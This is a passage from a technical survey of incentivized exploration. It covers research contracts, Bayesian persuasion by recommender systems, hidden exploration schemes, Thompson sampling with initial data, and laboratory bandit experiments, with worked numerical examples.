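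The company could avoid this if the researcher had money of her own. It could charge her 1.25 for the project and promise her the full 8 for a breakthrough. She would then work for both years and break even on average, and the company would make 1.25, compared with 1 from the one-year project. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) find in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* that hidden effort alone need not prevent an efficient outcome, because the researcher can pay up front. When the company also doesn't know how able the researcher is, it offers a choice of contracts. The more able researcher works for the efficient length of time, but the company stops the less able one too early, to make her contract less attractive to the more able one. Without discounting, the company can give the less able researcher the same bonus for a success at any time before her deadline, like the bonus of 6 in both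 years of the example.

### Stopping dates without a binding promise

A company may not be able to commit itself years ahead. In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2005) study an investor who funds an entrepreneur period by period. The entrepreneur can spend the money on the project or keep it. Bergemann and Hege find that funding ends too early whether or not the investor can see how the entrepreneur uses the money.

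The investor and the entrepreneur can both be better off when the investor can't see whether the entrepreneur is shirking. As in a team that waits for a breakthrough, visible shirking keeps the investor optimistic, so the entrepreneur can delay without losing the project. When the investor can't see shirking, the funding runs out after a limited time, which works like a deadline the investor couldn't otherwise commit to.

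*Incentives for Experimenting Agents* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2013) examines a similar relationship, in which the principal has to pay more for work today if the agent expects to earn more after a failure. The principal may therefore delay funding on purpose. If the company in the example postponed the second year until it was worth only half as much to the researcher, her gain from waiting would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and a first-year bonus of 5 would be enough. But the delay also wastes time. In the best equilibria that Hörner and Samuelson find, the agent does as much work as possible at the start, when the project is most promising. The principal and the agent then switch to the worst equilibrium that could follow, which leaves the agent little to gain by putting off the work.

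### Delegation without pay, and faked results

Sometimes the agent wants to explore more than the principal does. For example, a product manager may care more about a success than the company does, while the company bears the cost. In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, Guo (2016) studies how much freedom a principal who can't use payments should give such an agent. The agent also knows more than the principal about how promising the project was at the start.

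The principal does best to set a limit on exploration that moves closer after failures and further away after successes. A pessimistic agent is free to stop before the limit and does so, though she still explores longer than the principal would like. The limit stops an optimistic agent earlier than she would choose, and the most optimistic agents explore less than the principal would want if it knew what they know. The principal has no reason to change this rule later, so it doesn't need a binding promise.

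A bonus for success also gives the agent a reason to fake success. Klein (2016), in *The Importance of Being Honest*, considers an agent who can test a hypothesis honestly, do nothing, or use a known method that produces fake successes. The principal cares only about the first real success but can't tell it from a fake. Klein finds that the principal should also reward later successes. An agent whose first success was real knows that the hypothesis is true and can expect more successes, while one who faked it has learned nothing about the hypothesis. The later rewards are therefore worth more to the honest agent. When this works, the chance of fraud doesn't raise the cost of the contract. Later rewards can't prevent fraud if faking produces successes at least as fast as a true hypothesis would. The agent must also stay long enough to succeed again, so this approach gives little protection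 against a customer who takes a discount, invents a review and never returns.

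## Recommendations that make exploring worthwhile

A company can get its users to explore without paying them if it has seen more results than they have. In the models below, each agent makes one choice and leaves. She can't see what earlier agents did, but the company sees all of it and can send her a message before she chooses. It may recommend an arm because earlier results favour it, or because it wants to learn about it. She can't tell which, but if the first reason is likely enough, following the recommendation is her best choice.

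### Why naming an arm is enough

The company could send average scores, selected reviews or the complete record. The complete record doesn't work, because agents who see it follow the greedy rule. Most researchers consider only messages that name an arm. Such a recommendation is *incentive-compatible* if the agent does best to follow it, given her initial beliefs and what she knows about how the company produces its advice. For every arm $i$ that the company might name and every other arm $j$, this requires

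$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_i-\mu_j \mid \text{the company recommends } i\bigr]\;\ge\;0,$$

assuming that earlier agents followed their own recommendations.

The company loses nothing by sending only recommendations. Suppose it has a richer scheme, in which some messages would lead an agent to take arm 1 and others arm 2. It can replace each message with the name of the arm she would take after reading it. When she reads "arm 2", she knows only that the original message would have made arm 2 look better. Averaged over all such messages, arm 2 still looks better, so she takes it. Economists call this argument the *revelation principle*. Slivkins points out that it assumes agents reason correctly and the company sticks to its announced rule. The company must also know what the agents believe to work out which arm they would take after each message.

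### The most that advice can do in two rounds

Slivkins solves a case with two agents and two arms that give fixed rewards. Suppose arm 1 is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and arm 2 is worth 0.5 on average. The first agent takes arm 1, so the company learns what that arm is worth. The company now wants the second agent to try arm 2.

If the company tells her what it knows, she tries arm 2 only when arm 1 is worth nothing, which has a probability of 0.4. If it tells her nothing, she takes arm 1. But it could also use the following rule. When arm 1 is worth nothing, it always says "arm 2". When arm 1 is worth 1, it says "arm 2" with probability $x$ and "arm 1" otherwise. By Bayes' rule, an agent who hears "arm 2" gives arm 1 a probability of

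$$\frac{0.6\,x}{0.4+0.6\,x}$$

of being worth 1, and this is also the reward she expects from it. She tries arm 2 if the result is below 0.5, which means that $x$ must be below 2/3. With $x=0.65$, for example, she hears "arm 2" with probability 0.79 and then expects 0.494 from arm 1, so she follows the advice. If she hears "arm 1", she knows that it is worth 1 and takes it. As $x$ approaches 2/3, the probability that she tries arm 2 approaches 0.8, twice what full disclosure achieves.

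No other rule can do better. Whatever the company says, her estimate of arm 1 must average 0.6 over all the messages she might receive. The estimate is below 0.5 when she takes arm 2, and it is never more than 1. If she takes arm 2 with probability $P$, then 0.6 can be at most $0.5P+(1-P)$, so $P$ can be at most 0.8. Full disclosure does worse because it lowers her estimate to zero when anything below 0.5 would be enough. The better rule lowers her estimate by less, so it can do so in more cases.

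This is an example of *Bayesian persuasion*, in which one party commits to a rule for what it will say and another, who knows the rule, acts on the message. A school does something similar when it sets a grading policy, since grades are messages to employers. Slivkins takes the solution method from a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

Advice can't always persuade people to explore. In the earlier example, everybody knew that product A satisfied them 60 percent of the time and expected product B to satisfy them 55 percent of the time. The first person advised to use B would know that everyone before her had used A, and that no result with A could have made B look better than A. She would ignore the advice, though a payment of just over 0.05 would persuade her. Slivkins proves that, with two arms, an incentive-compatible scheme can get arm 2 tried only if some run of results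 with arm 1 would make arm 2 look better than arm 1.

### Sharing the exploration among a queue of agents

When more agents are to come, the company doesn't have to rely on the second one. Kremer and colleagues give an example in which the first arm's fixed reward is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, with an average of 2, and the second arm's is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, with an average of 0. The first agent takes the first arm. If the company disclosed that arm's reward, the second agent would try the other arm only if the reward was negative, which has a one in six chance. Instead, the company keeps the reward private and recommends the second arm to the second agent whenever the first is worth 1 or less. Rewards in that range average 0, the same as the second arm, so the second agent is just willing to follow the recommendation, and the chance that she tries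 the second arm doubles to one in three.

If the first arm is worth more than 1, the company leaves exploring to a later agent. The third agent may hear "second arm" because the second agent has tried it and found it better, or because the first arm is worth only a little more than 1 and the company wants her to explore. She gains in the first case and loses in the second. The company can raise the highest first-arm value at which she explores until her expected gain and loss are equal. By the equation that Kremer and colleagues derive, this limit is 2.46 for the third agent, 3.57 for the fourth and 4.45 for the fifth. The sixth would explore whatever the first arm was worth. (Their worked example has a limit of 3.23 for the third agent, which doesn't satisfy the equation.) Only one of these agents explores, and everyone after her gets the better arm.

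They prove that the best policy for two arms with fixed rewards always has this form, so the worse the first arm is, the sooner somebody tries the second. Because an agent gives up less by exploring when the first arm is poor, the company can ask her to explore in more cases. The number of agents the company needs to be sure of trying both arms doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. The average loss per agent, compared with a company that could choose for everyone, falls in proportion to $1/T$. In a small crowd, some exploration isn't worthwhile. With a hundred agents in the example, the company would leave the second arm untried if the first was worth more than about 4.1.

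Persuasion is easier when agents don't know their place in the queue. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in it wants what is best for the average agent, and so does the company. For example, drivers might know only whether they are travelling before, during or after rush hour. Kremer and colleagues show that in this case only the first driver in each period should explore, and that longer periods give better results. They also find that a company with some money should spend it all on the second agent, because the sooner she explores, the more people benefit.

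### Hiding exploration among honest advice

When rewards are fixed, one trial is enough to learn an arm's reward. When rewards vary, the company needs many trials, and Kremer and colleagues describe finding the best policy as a difficult, unsolved problem. Slivkins uses a simpler method called *hidden persuasion*. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the company recommends whichever arm it wants the agent to try. Otherwise, it recommends the arm that looks better given its data.

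Let $G$ be the amount by which arm 2 is ahead of arm 1 on the company's data, which is negative when arm 1 looks better. Honest advice to take arm 2 is valuable to agents if $G$ is often positive, or positive by a wide margin. The quantity that measures this is

$$F=\mathbb{E}\bigl[G\cdot\mathbf 1\{G>0\}\bigr],$$

which counts $G$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. In the two-round case, $G$ is 0.5 with probability 0.4, so $F$ is 0.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Slivkins proves that agents do best to follow the advice whenever $\varepsilon<F/3$.

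The proof needs to consider only an agent who hears "arm 2". Arm 1 is ahead on average, so if "arm 2" is good advice, "arm 1" must be good advice too. Honest recommendations of arm 2 add $(1-\varepsilon)F$ to what she expects to gain by following. The others do the most harm if the company names arm 2 only when it looks worse. Let $d$ be arm 1's initial lead. Since $G$ averages $-d$ overall and its positive part averages $F$, its negative part averages $-(F+d)$. Her expected gain is therefore at least

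$$(1-\varepsilon)F-\varepsilon(F+d)=F-\varepsilon(2F+d),$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon$ is below $F/(2F+d)$. Neither $F$ nor $d$ can be more than 1, so $2F+d$ is at most 3, and $\varepsilon<F/3$ is enough.

In the two-round case, this lets the company use one recommendation in fifteen as it likes. The bound is cautious because it covers even a company that names arm 2 only at the worst times. If the company always names arm 2 when it isn't giving honest advice, the same calculation gives a limit of $F/(F+d)$, or 2/3, as before.

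Noise reduces how much exploration the company can hide. Suppose the first of two new products is equally likely to satisfy users 80 or 40 percent of the time, and the second satisfies them 55 percent of the time on average. If the company knew how good the first product was, $F$ would be 0.075 and it could push the second product in up to 60 percent of its recommendations. After only one use of the first product, $F$ is 0.02 and the limit is 29 percent. The company therefore benefits from letting several people use the first product before it starts to explore.

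### Turning a bandit algorithm into advice

Slivkins repeats this method to run a whole trial. The company first lets $N_0$ agents take arm 1. For each later agent, with probability $\varepsilon$, it recommends the arm picked by an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as UCB, and feeds the reward back to the algorithm. Otherwise, it recommends the arm that looks best on the data from the initial and exploratory rounds. The same $\varepsilon$ remains safe throughout because extra data can only improve the company's judgment of when arm 2 is better, so $F$ can't fall.

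The algorithm learns as usual, but more slowly. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/15, it gets about 67,000 rounds from a million agents. Averaged over the agents' prior beliefs, regret is at most $N_0$ plus $1/\varepsilon$ times the algorithm's own regret over the rounds it gets. If the algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt T$, persuasion multiplies it by about $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.9.

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) develops the method for any number of arms. The company divides the agents into groups of a fixed size $L$ and picks one person from each group at random to explore. In the two-round case, groups of two would be enough. With three arms, an agent who hears "arm 3" might prefer either of the others, so the company needs data on both before it can persuade her. It first collects results for arm 1. Then it recommends whichever arm looks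 best on those results, which may be arm 2, and hides trials of arm 2 among these honest recommendations. Once it has results for both arms, it does the same for arm 3, so an agent who hears "arm 3" may be getting honest advice. This works if every arm has some chance of looking best, by a clear margin, once the company has enough data on the arms before it.

Kremer and colleagues had already proposed a scheme for two arms with noisy rewards, but its total regret can grow roughly like $T^{2/3}$. Everyone in a large block of agents gets the same recommendation, even if the arm turns out to be poor after a few trials. Mansour and colleagues drop poor arms as the evidence comes in. With $m$ arms and a gap of $\Delta$ between the best two, their regret is at most of order

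$$C+\min\Bigl\{\frac{m\log T}{\Delta},\ \sqrt{mT\log T}\Bigr\},$$

where $C$ depends on the agents' initial beliefs and can be very large. Apart from $C$, this grows about as slowly as it would if the company could choose for the agents. For this version, the company doesn't need to know exactly what agents believe. It needs the order in which they rank the arms at the start, a rough figure for the lowest reward they expect from any arm, and a safe upper limit on one further number that depends on their beliefs. Agents can therefore differ somewhat in their initial beliefs.

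These bounds assume that the company wants a high total reward for its users, but it may only want to identify the best arm. Mansour and colleagues show that the method also works for this goal, because the company can plug in an algorithm designed for it. After an initial stage, the algorithm's answer is exactly as reliable as it would have been after $1/L$ as many rounds of ordinary use, so with groups of two, the company needs twice as many agents. A regulator could use the same method to find and ban the worst arms, which users would never explore in detail by themselves.

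Advice may also give the company a more representative sample than payments do. Mansour and colleagues note that paying patients to join a medical trial may attract poorer people, and that discounts attract customers who care most about price.

### How fast to promote a new product

All these schemes start with an arm that people take without being persuaded, and the company uses what it learns from that arm. The company can't start this way with a new film that nobody wants to watch. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, consider how a company might promote such a film to a steady stream of users.

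A user gains 1 from watching a good film and nothing from watching a bad one. Either way, she gives up $c$ in time or money. She initially believes the film is good with probability $p_0 < c$, so she won't watch it without a recommendation. If the film is good, the company receives proof of this at rate $\lambda(\rho+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of users who watch and $\rho$ represents the company's own research. Until it has proof, the company recommends the film to a randomly chosen share $\alpha$ of users, a practice Che and Hörner call "spam". Once it has proof, it recommends the film to everyone.

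Let $p$ be the company's belief that the film is good when no proof has arrived. Users follow a recommendation as long as

$$\alpha\;\le\;\frac{(1-c)(p_0-p)}{(1-p_0)(c-p)}.$$

When the film comes out, $p$ equals $p_0$ and the limit is zero, because the company can't have learned anything yet and users have no reason to believe its recommendations. Over time, users think it more likely that proof has arrived, so the company can send more unwarranted recommendations. It stops sending them when the lack of proof has made it too pessimistic about the film.

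In one of Che and Hörner's examples, $c$ is 2/3, the film is equally likely to be good or bad, $\lambda$ is 0.8, $\rho$ is 0.25 and the discount rate is 0.1. Suppose the rates are per month. If the company could make everyone watch, it would do so for about 0.6 months and give up when its belief that the film is good had fallen to 35 percent. If it can only give advice, it gives up at the same belief but takes 1.8 months to reach it. The share of users who get an unwarranted recommendation rises from zero to 31 percent and then drops back to zero. Just before the drop, a user who receives a recommendation thinks there is a 48 percent chance that it rests on proof. If it doesn't, the film still has a 35 percent chance of being good. The film's overall chance of being good is therefore two thirds, just enough to make watching worthwhile.

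The process starts with the company's own research, because the company could never make a credible recommendation if $\rho$ were zero. A company that tested product B itself could likewise persuade people to try B, even though they already know how good A is. Che and Hörner mention the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs. Such research replaces some exploration by users and makes them more willing to do the rest.

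Users in this model can't see one another's recommendations. If they could, they would know that a recommendation sent to only a third of them was spam. The company would have to recommend the film to everyone, starting at a random moment so that nobody could tell whether proof had just arrived. In the example, a company without proof would start such a campaign only 31 percent of the time. Che and Hörner prove that public recommendations slow exploration on average and leave users worse off overall.

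### What agents are not told

These schemes work only because the company withholds information from people while it experiments on them. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), an interview with Hörner, describes systems that benefit people collectively but can be harder on some individuals. Mansour and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by arguing that exploration doesn't lower any agent's expected reward. An agent can always ignore the advice and take the arm that looked best at the start. If the advice is incentive-compatible, she expects at least as much from following it.

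This reply compares her with someone who knows nothing about earlier results, but she might prefer a comparison with someone who knows everything the company knows. In the example with rewards from −1 to 5 and −5 to 5, an unaided agent expects 2. If many more agents are to come, the second to fifth agents also expect exactly 2, because the company uses all the value of its information to make them explore. Under full disclosure, the second would expect 2.08 and every later agent 2.25. With advice, the sixth expects 2.17 and everyone after her expects 2.60. The second to sixth agents are therefore worse off than under full disclosure, by a total of 0.93, while every later agent gains 0.35. By the ninth agent, the total gain exceeds the total loss.

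The guarantee also holds only on average over what the company might know. In the two-round case, the company sometimes recommends arm 2 when it knows that arm 1 is worth 1, and an agent who follows this advice loses 0.5 on average. Medical researchers accept something similar when they withhold a trial's results so far, because patients and doctors might come to favour whichever treatment was ahead. Mansour and colleagues understand the rules on informed consent to require telling patients some facts about a trial, but not these results.

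But patients in a trial know they are in one, and the reply to the objection works only if agents know how the company produces its advice. A user who takes every recommendation for an honest opinion lacks that protection. In the two-round case, the company could send her to arm 2 every time, giving her an expected reward of 0.5 instead of the 0.6 she could expect by choosing for herself.

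## When recommendations need more data or lose their force

A company can hide exploration among honest recommendations only after it has enough results to make its honest advice worth following. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, study how many results it needs and how long they take to collect. They find that once the company has these results, it can use a standard bandit algorithm unchanged.

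### Thompson sampling with a head start

That algorithm is *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933. In each round, the company draws one possible set of average rewards at random from its current beliefs and recommends the arm that would be best if the draw were correct. It therefore recommends each arm with the probability that, given its data, that arm is the best.

Suppose agents believe that the success rates of two arms follow Beta$(2,1)$ and Beta$(1,1)$ distributions, with means of 67 and 50 percent. If the company has no data, Thompson sampling recommends arm 2 at random a third of the time, and an agent who follows that advice expects to lose 1/6 relative to choosing arm 1. If the company has one result from each arm, which the agent can't see, her expected loss falls to 1/24. With two results from each, she expects to gain 1/40, so she follows the advice. With unlimited data,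 she would expect to gain 1/4.

Sellke and Slivkins prove that more data never weaken the incentive to follow, provided the qualities of the arms are independent. Take what an agent gains by choosing the recommended arm $i$ instead of arm $j$, and multiply it by the probability that she hears "arm $i$". The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_t[\mu_i-\mu_j]\cdot\Pr\nolimits_t[\text{arm } i \text{ is best}]\,\Bigr],$$

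where the subscript $t$ refers to the company's data at time $t$. A success with arm $i$ raises both factors, and a success with arm $j$ lowers both. Since the factors move together, the average of their product can't fall as results come in. If agents expect the same reward from every arm at the start, it begins at zero, and Thompson sampling needs no initial data at all.

Otherwise, the company needs enough samples of each arm to make the product positive. Sellke and Slivkins prove that it is enough to have

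$$N=\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

of them, where $C$ is a constant. To find $\varepsilon$, take the expected amount by which one arm beats another, counting zero when it doesn't, and choose the pair of arms for which this is smallest. The smallest probability that any arm is the best one is $\delta$. After $N$ samples, the company's estimates are typically off by about $1/\sqrt N$, and this error has to be small compared with $\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 1/12 and $\delta$ is 1/3, so the formula gives 158 samples times $C$. Two samples of each arm were enough, so the theorem is very cautious here.

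The company must fix in advance when it will switch to Thompson sampling. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, the timing could reveal information about the arms. Suppose its initial tests last longer when arm 2 is good. An agent who could tell that the tests were already over would think arm 2 less likely to be good, and might ignore a recommendation to try it.

After the switch, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ arms and $T$ agents, whatever the prior beliefs. The need to persuade people therefore adds a fixed amount of regret at the start. In the simpler scheme that explored in one round out of fifteen, this need multiplied regret by almost four for the whole trial.

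### What the first samples cost

If the agents' beliefs about each arm come from a fixed, finite list, the number of initial samples needed per arm grows at most in proportion to the number of arms. If the beliefs are Beta distributions with bounded parameters, it grows only logarithmically. The company could pay agents for these samples and then rely on advice alone. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a restaurant platform could charge each new restaurant an entry fee to subsidize its first visits.

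A company that can't pay has to persuade people to supply the first samples too. Suppose it wants to be certain of getting arm 2 tried by at least one of $T$ agents. Whenever it recommends arm 2, the arm must look at least as good as arm 1 to the person who hears the advice. The company can do no better than to recommend arm 2 to all $T$ agents when it is the better arm and to only one when it is worse. Even then, agents' total expected gain from the advice must not be negative, so

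$$T\;\ge\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\mu_1-\mu_2)_+]}{\mathbb{E}[(\mu_2-\mu_1)_+]},$$

where the plus signs again set negative differences to zero. In the example this is 1/4 divided by 1/12, so the company needs at least three agents.

The number of agents the company needs rises steeply with the strength of agents' beliefs. If agents start at Beta$(20,10)$ and Beta$(10,10)$, the expected success rates are the same as before, but agents hold their beliefs as firmly as if they had seen about ten times as much evidence. The company then needs at least about 22 agents. With Beta$(200,100)$ and Beta$(100,100)$, it needs more than 100,000. Sellke and Slivkins prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable when agents have strong beliefs about at least two arms and expect clearly different rewards from them.

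If agents have firm beliefs about only one arm, such as a familiar product, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly with the strength of those beliefs. But advice can get agents to try a new product only if the familiar one has some chance of being worse than the new one is expected to be. Sellke and Slivkins show that, apart from some degenerate cases, the same condition must hold for every rival of the arm being recommended.

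They also give a method that takes at most a fixed power of the minimum time, unless some arm's prior is very narrow. The company starts with a tiny chance of having a whole block of agents try arm 2. If that has happened, the company has data on arm 2 and can recommend it to later agents when it looks good. These recommendations give agents more reason to follow a recommendation of arm 2, so the company can raise the chance of exploring by a fixed percentage in each block. A chance that starts at one in a million and grows by 1 percent per block reaches certainty after about 1,400 blocks. If the company could hide only one exploratory block among every million, it would need about a million blocks.

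The delay can also grow exponentially with the number of arms. Suppose the average reward of each familiar arm could be anything from 0 to 1, while the new arm's can't be more than 0.4. An agent who hears "new arm" could instead pick a familiar arm at random and expect the average of their rewards. With 100 familiar arms, that average is below 0.4 in only about one case in 4,000, and with 200 arms in fewer than one in two million. The new arm is therefore almost never the better choice, so the company can hide very little exploration among honest recommendations of it. But if every arm has a reasonable chance of beating the highest reward that agents expect from any arm, the time an improved version of the method needs grows only in proportion to the number of arms.

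### Rankings and longer tasks

People often want more than the name of one product, and the company may not know which products a customer can use. In *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024), the company draws a set of average rewards, as in Thompson sampling, and then turns the draw into a message by a fixed, public rule. The message might be a ranking of all the products. A customer whose shop has run out of the top one takes the next on the list, so the company doesn't need to know what is in stock.

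A ranking needs more initial data than a single recommendation, because an agent must be willing to rely on every part of it. If there are $K$ arms whose average rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, any particular ranking has probability only $1/K!$, and arms next to each other in the ranking differ by about $1/K$. Kalvit and colleagues show that order $K^3\log K$ samples per arm are enough. For single recommendations with the same beliefs, Sellke and Slivkins need only order $\log K$ samples per arm.

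Kalvit and colleagues also allow agents to believe that the qualities of different arms are related. Their guarantee depends only on the initial data, so an agent still does best to follow the advice even if earlier agents ignored it. They prove similar results for UCB and the greedy rule, but their bounds there require much more initial data. These bounds only give amounts of data that are sufficient, so they don't prove that Thompson sampling needs less.

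In *reinforcement learning*, an agent makes a chain of decisions, each of which affects what it faces next, just as a driver who turns left at one junction meets different junctions afterwards. *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (Simchowitz and Slivkins, 2021) extends hidden exploration to these problems. Its HiddenHallucination algorithm again hides one exploring agent in each batch. The company designs a record of past results, works out what plan a self-interested agent would choose in response, and recommends that plan to the exploring agent. In an ordinary bandit problem, it could simply name the arm it wanted this agent to try. *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) uses the same algorithm to collect initial data when each choice is a bundle of items.

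### Agents with different beliefs

Most of these schemes require agents to share the same beliefs and the company to know those beliefs. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) replaces both requirements with the assumption that each agent is unsure of her place in the queue.

Their argument uses *swap regret*. Ordinary regret compares the company's recommendations with recommending one arm to everyone. To calculate swap regret, we group the agents by the arm they were recommended, work out how much better each group would have done if all its members had switched to some other arm, and add up the gains.

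Suppose a company has advised 100 people, 60 to use product A and 40 to use product B. B satisfied 20 of the 40, but A would have satisfied 30 of them. If the advice to use A was right, swap regret is ten satisfying uses, or 0.10 per person. Someone who is told to use B, and thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 100, expects to gain 10/40, or 0.25, by using A instead. This expected gain is the swap regret per person divided by the share of people told to use B. If swap regret were zero, she could expect to gain nothing by ignoring the advice.

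Some algorithms keep regret low on every possible sequence of rewards. If the company uses one, an agent can expect its advice to have low regret whatever she believes about the products, so the company doesn't need to know her beliefs. If she thinks rewards change only slowly, low ordinary regret also implies low swap regret.

An agent who knows that she is the 113,495th customer can't rely much on an average over all customers. But few people know their exact place, and Ramalingam and colleagues require only that an agent think she is equally likely to be anywhere in some long enough stretch of the queue. They use an algorithm called Exp4.S, which keeps regret low on all such stretches at once, so agents can have different beliefs about where they are. As the total number of agents $T$ grows, the stretch must grow somewhat faster than $\sqrt T$. With a million customers, that suggests an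 uncertainty of around 500 places either way.

That figure describes how the requirement grows and may be far too small in practice. For a stretch of $L$ agents, the bound on average regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\log(TK)}/L$. With two arms, a million agents and $L=1{,}000$, the bound is more than 5, ignoring the constant factor. This is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because average regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound falls to 0.01 only when $L$ is about 540,000. A company that knows how uncertain its agents are can get a smaller bound by tuning the algorithm to the stretch length $L$. For stretches of 10,000, the bound is then about 0.04, but the company loses its guarantee over much longer stretches.

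Each agent must also think that every arm has some minimum chance of being the best by a clear margin. Otherwise she might expect to hear "B" so rarely that even a small swap regret, divided by how often she hears it, would leave her a large gain from ignoring the advice. The result is also only an approximate equilibrium. If everyone else follows the advice, an agent may still gain a little by ignoring it, and Ramalingam and colleagues assume that she follows it anyway.

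### Agents who know something the company doesn't

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) shows how private information can cause incentive-compatible advice to fail. For example, a driver may hear a traffic report on the radio, or a diner may have friends who have tried the restaurant.

In the main example, arm 1 has a fixed reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Arm 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Half the agents privately see everything that earlier agents did and earned. The first agent takes arm 1. If it turns out to be worth more than 0.4, anyone who has seen this will refuse to try arm 2. The company can't tell who has seen it, so if it gives only advice that every agent would do best to follow, it can't recommend arm 2. Nobody then tries arm 2 in these cases, and the average loss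 is 0.072 per agent, however many arrive. If the company knew which agents had seen the record, it could give them honest advice and use the rest to explore.

Chakarov and colleagues therefore stop requiring that everyone follow the advice. They assume only *Pareto-optimal behaviour*, meaning that an agent never takes an arm if another is at least as good in every situation she considers possible and better in some. In the example, the company can keep recommending arm 2 occasionally, using the scheme of Kremer and colleagues. Informed agents refuse, but half the agents are uninformed, so an uninformed agent soon tries it. If every agent saw the whole record, no message could help.

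The company can also send messages that aren't recommendations. Suppose arm 1 is worth 0.5 and arm 2 is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The first agent is indifferent, so the company can't count on her to try arm 2. If she tries it, the company tells the next agent what it was worth. If she doesn't, the company sends the next agent a random number between 0.5 and 1. An agent who receives a number in that range knows it is either arm 2's actual reward or random. She expects more than 0.5 from arm 2 if the number is real and 0.5 if it is random, so she takes arm 2.

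But requiring Pareto-optimal behaviour can also leave agents too much freedom. In another example, one of two arms is worth 0.5 and the other nothing, and nobody knows which is which or how likely each case is. A third arm is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 0.55. Agents may all take the third arm even after they know it is worth only 0.25, because neither of the others is sure to be better. An obedient agent would try one of the others when the company asked her to, and everyone would then know which was worth 0.5.

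Exploration can also fail if agents ignore small differences. Suppose arm 1 is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and arm 2 is worth slightly less than 0.5 on average. Agents who don't switch for a small gain may all take arm 2, so the company never finds out whether arm 1 is worth 1. All these examples have fixed rewards, and they show what can happen without measuring how often it does.

### Showing selected results

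Even without private information, a user may not trust advice from an algorithm she doesn't understand. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) has the company show her actual results instead. As Kalvit and colleagues describe the scheme, each user sees the choices and rewards of a set of earlier users. The company picks that set before the results exist, so it can't select only the results that suit it. As long as the user responds sensibly to the results she sees, she doesn't have to work out what the company might be hiding behind a recommendation.

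Partial records can help later users choose correctly. Suppose one product satisfies people 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and people use whichever has the better average. As in the earlier example of early reviews, a shared record that starts with one review of each product has a 20 percent chance of permanently turning everyone away from the better one. Now suppose the first 5,000 users are divided into 100 groups of 50, and each group has its own pair of early reviews and a record that only its members see. In about 20 groups everyone uses the worse product, and in about 30 everyone uses the better one. These groups together produce about 1,000 results for the worse product and 1,500 for the better one. Later users who see all these results will almost certainly choose the better product.

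These fixed groups may explore too much when one product is clearly worse and too little when the two are close. Immorlica and colleagues point out that the best regret rates, such as order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, require the amount of exploration to depend on the results. Many agents must then explore after some results and exploit after others, even though the company fixed in advance whose results they will see. The guarantee from Immorlica and colleagues depends on a parameter that describes how agents choose, instead of on prior beliefs. According to Kalvit and colleagues, the guaranteed regret grows much faster with the number of arms than it does under Thompson sampling.

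### Customers who come back

These models also assume that each agent chooses only once. An agent who comes back has results of her own, which the company can't hide from her. In the earlier two-round case, the company could get a newcomer to try arm 2 with probability almost 0.8. A returning agent who has already used arm 1 knows what it is worth, so she tries arm 2 only if arm 1 gave her nothing, which happens with probability 0.4.

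When rewards vary, the company loses its advantage more gradually. Suppose again that one product is equally likely to satisfy users 80 or 40 percent of the time, and a newer one satisfies them 55 percent of the time on average. A company that knows how good the first product is can recommend the newer one to newcomers whenever the first is poor, and up to 60 percent of the time when the first is good. That 60 percent limit falls to 30 percent for a customer whom the first product has satisfied once, and each further satisfying use halves it again.

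After one disappointment with the first product, a customer expects it to satisfy her only 50 percent of the time, so she tries the newer one without persuasion. If the company can see its customers' results, it can leave the satisfied ones alone and learn from the others. Customers who expect to return may also explore for their own benefit, or share results under rules like those of Barnea and colleagues. But someone who has used the first product many times knows its quality almost as well as the company does. The company can then influence her only with information about the newer product, and it has none until somebody has tried it.

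## What people and firms do in experiments and in the field

Theory predicts that people who can see one another's results will free-ride by waiting for somebody else to explore. But people may also explore too little because they dislike risk, are impatient or misjudge the odds, even when they can't see anyone else's results. To measure free-riding, researchers need a comparison in which only the chance to learn from others changes. They can create one in a laboratory. Studies of oil companies involve far larger stakes but rely more on assumptions.

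### The same game with and without a free ride

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had 100 people play the exponential bandit game in 20 pairs and 20 groups of three. Each player had a safe arm that paid 10 units a second and a risky arm that was equally likely to be good or bad. A good arm paid 2,500 units about once every 100 seconds, and a bad one never paid. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average, which gave all players the same reason to discount later payoffs. Players could switch arms at any time and saw one another's choices and earnings. Everyone played six games and kept the earnings from one of them, at one Australian dollar per 100 units.

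In half of the groups, the members' risky arms were linked, so they were either all good or all bad. In the other half, each arm's quality was independent, so members could learn nothing about their own arms from another member's success. Hoelzemann and Klein used the same random draws in both halves. Risk aversion, impatience and error are present in both, so if players with linked arms explore less, the likely reason is that they can learn from each other.

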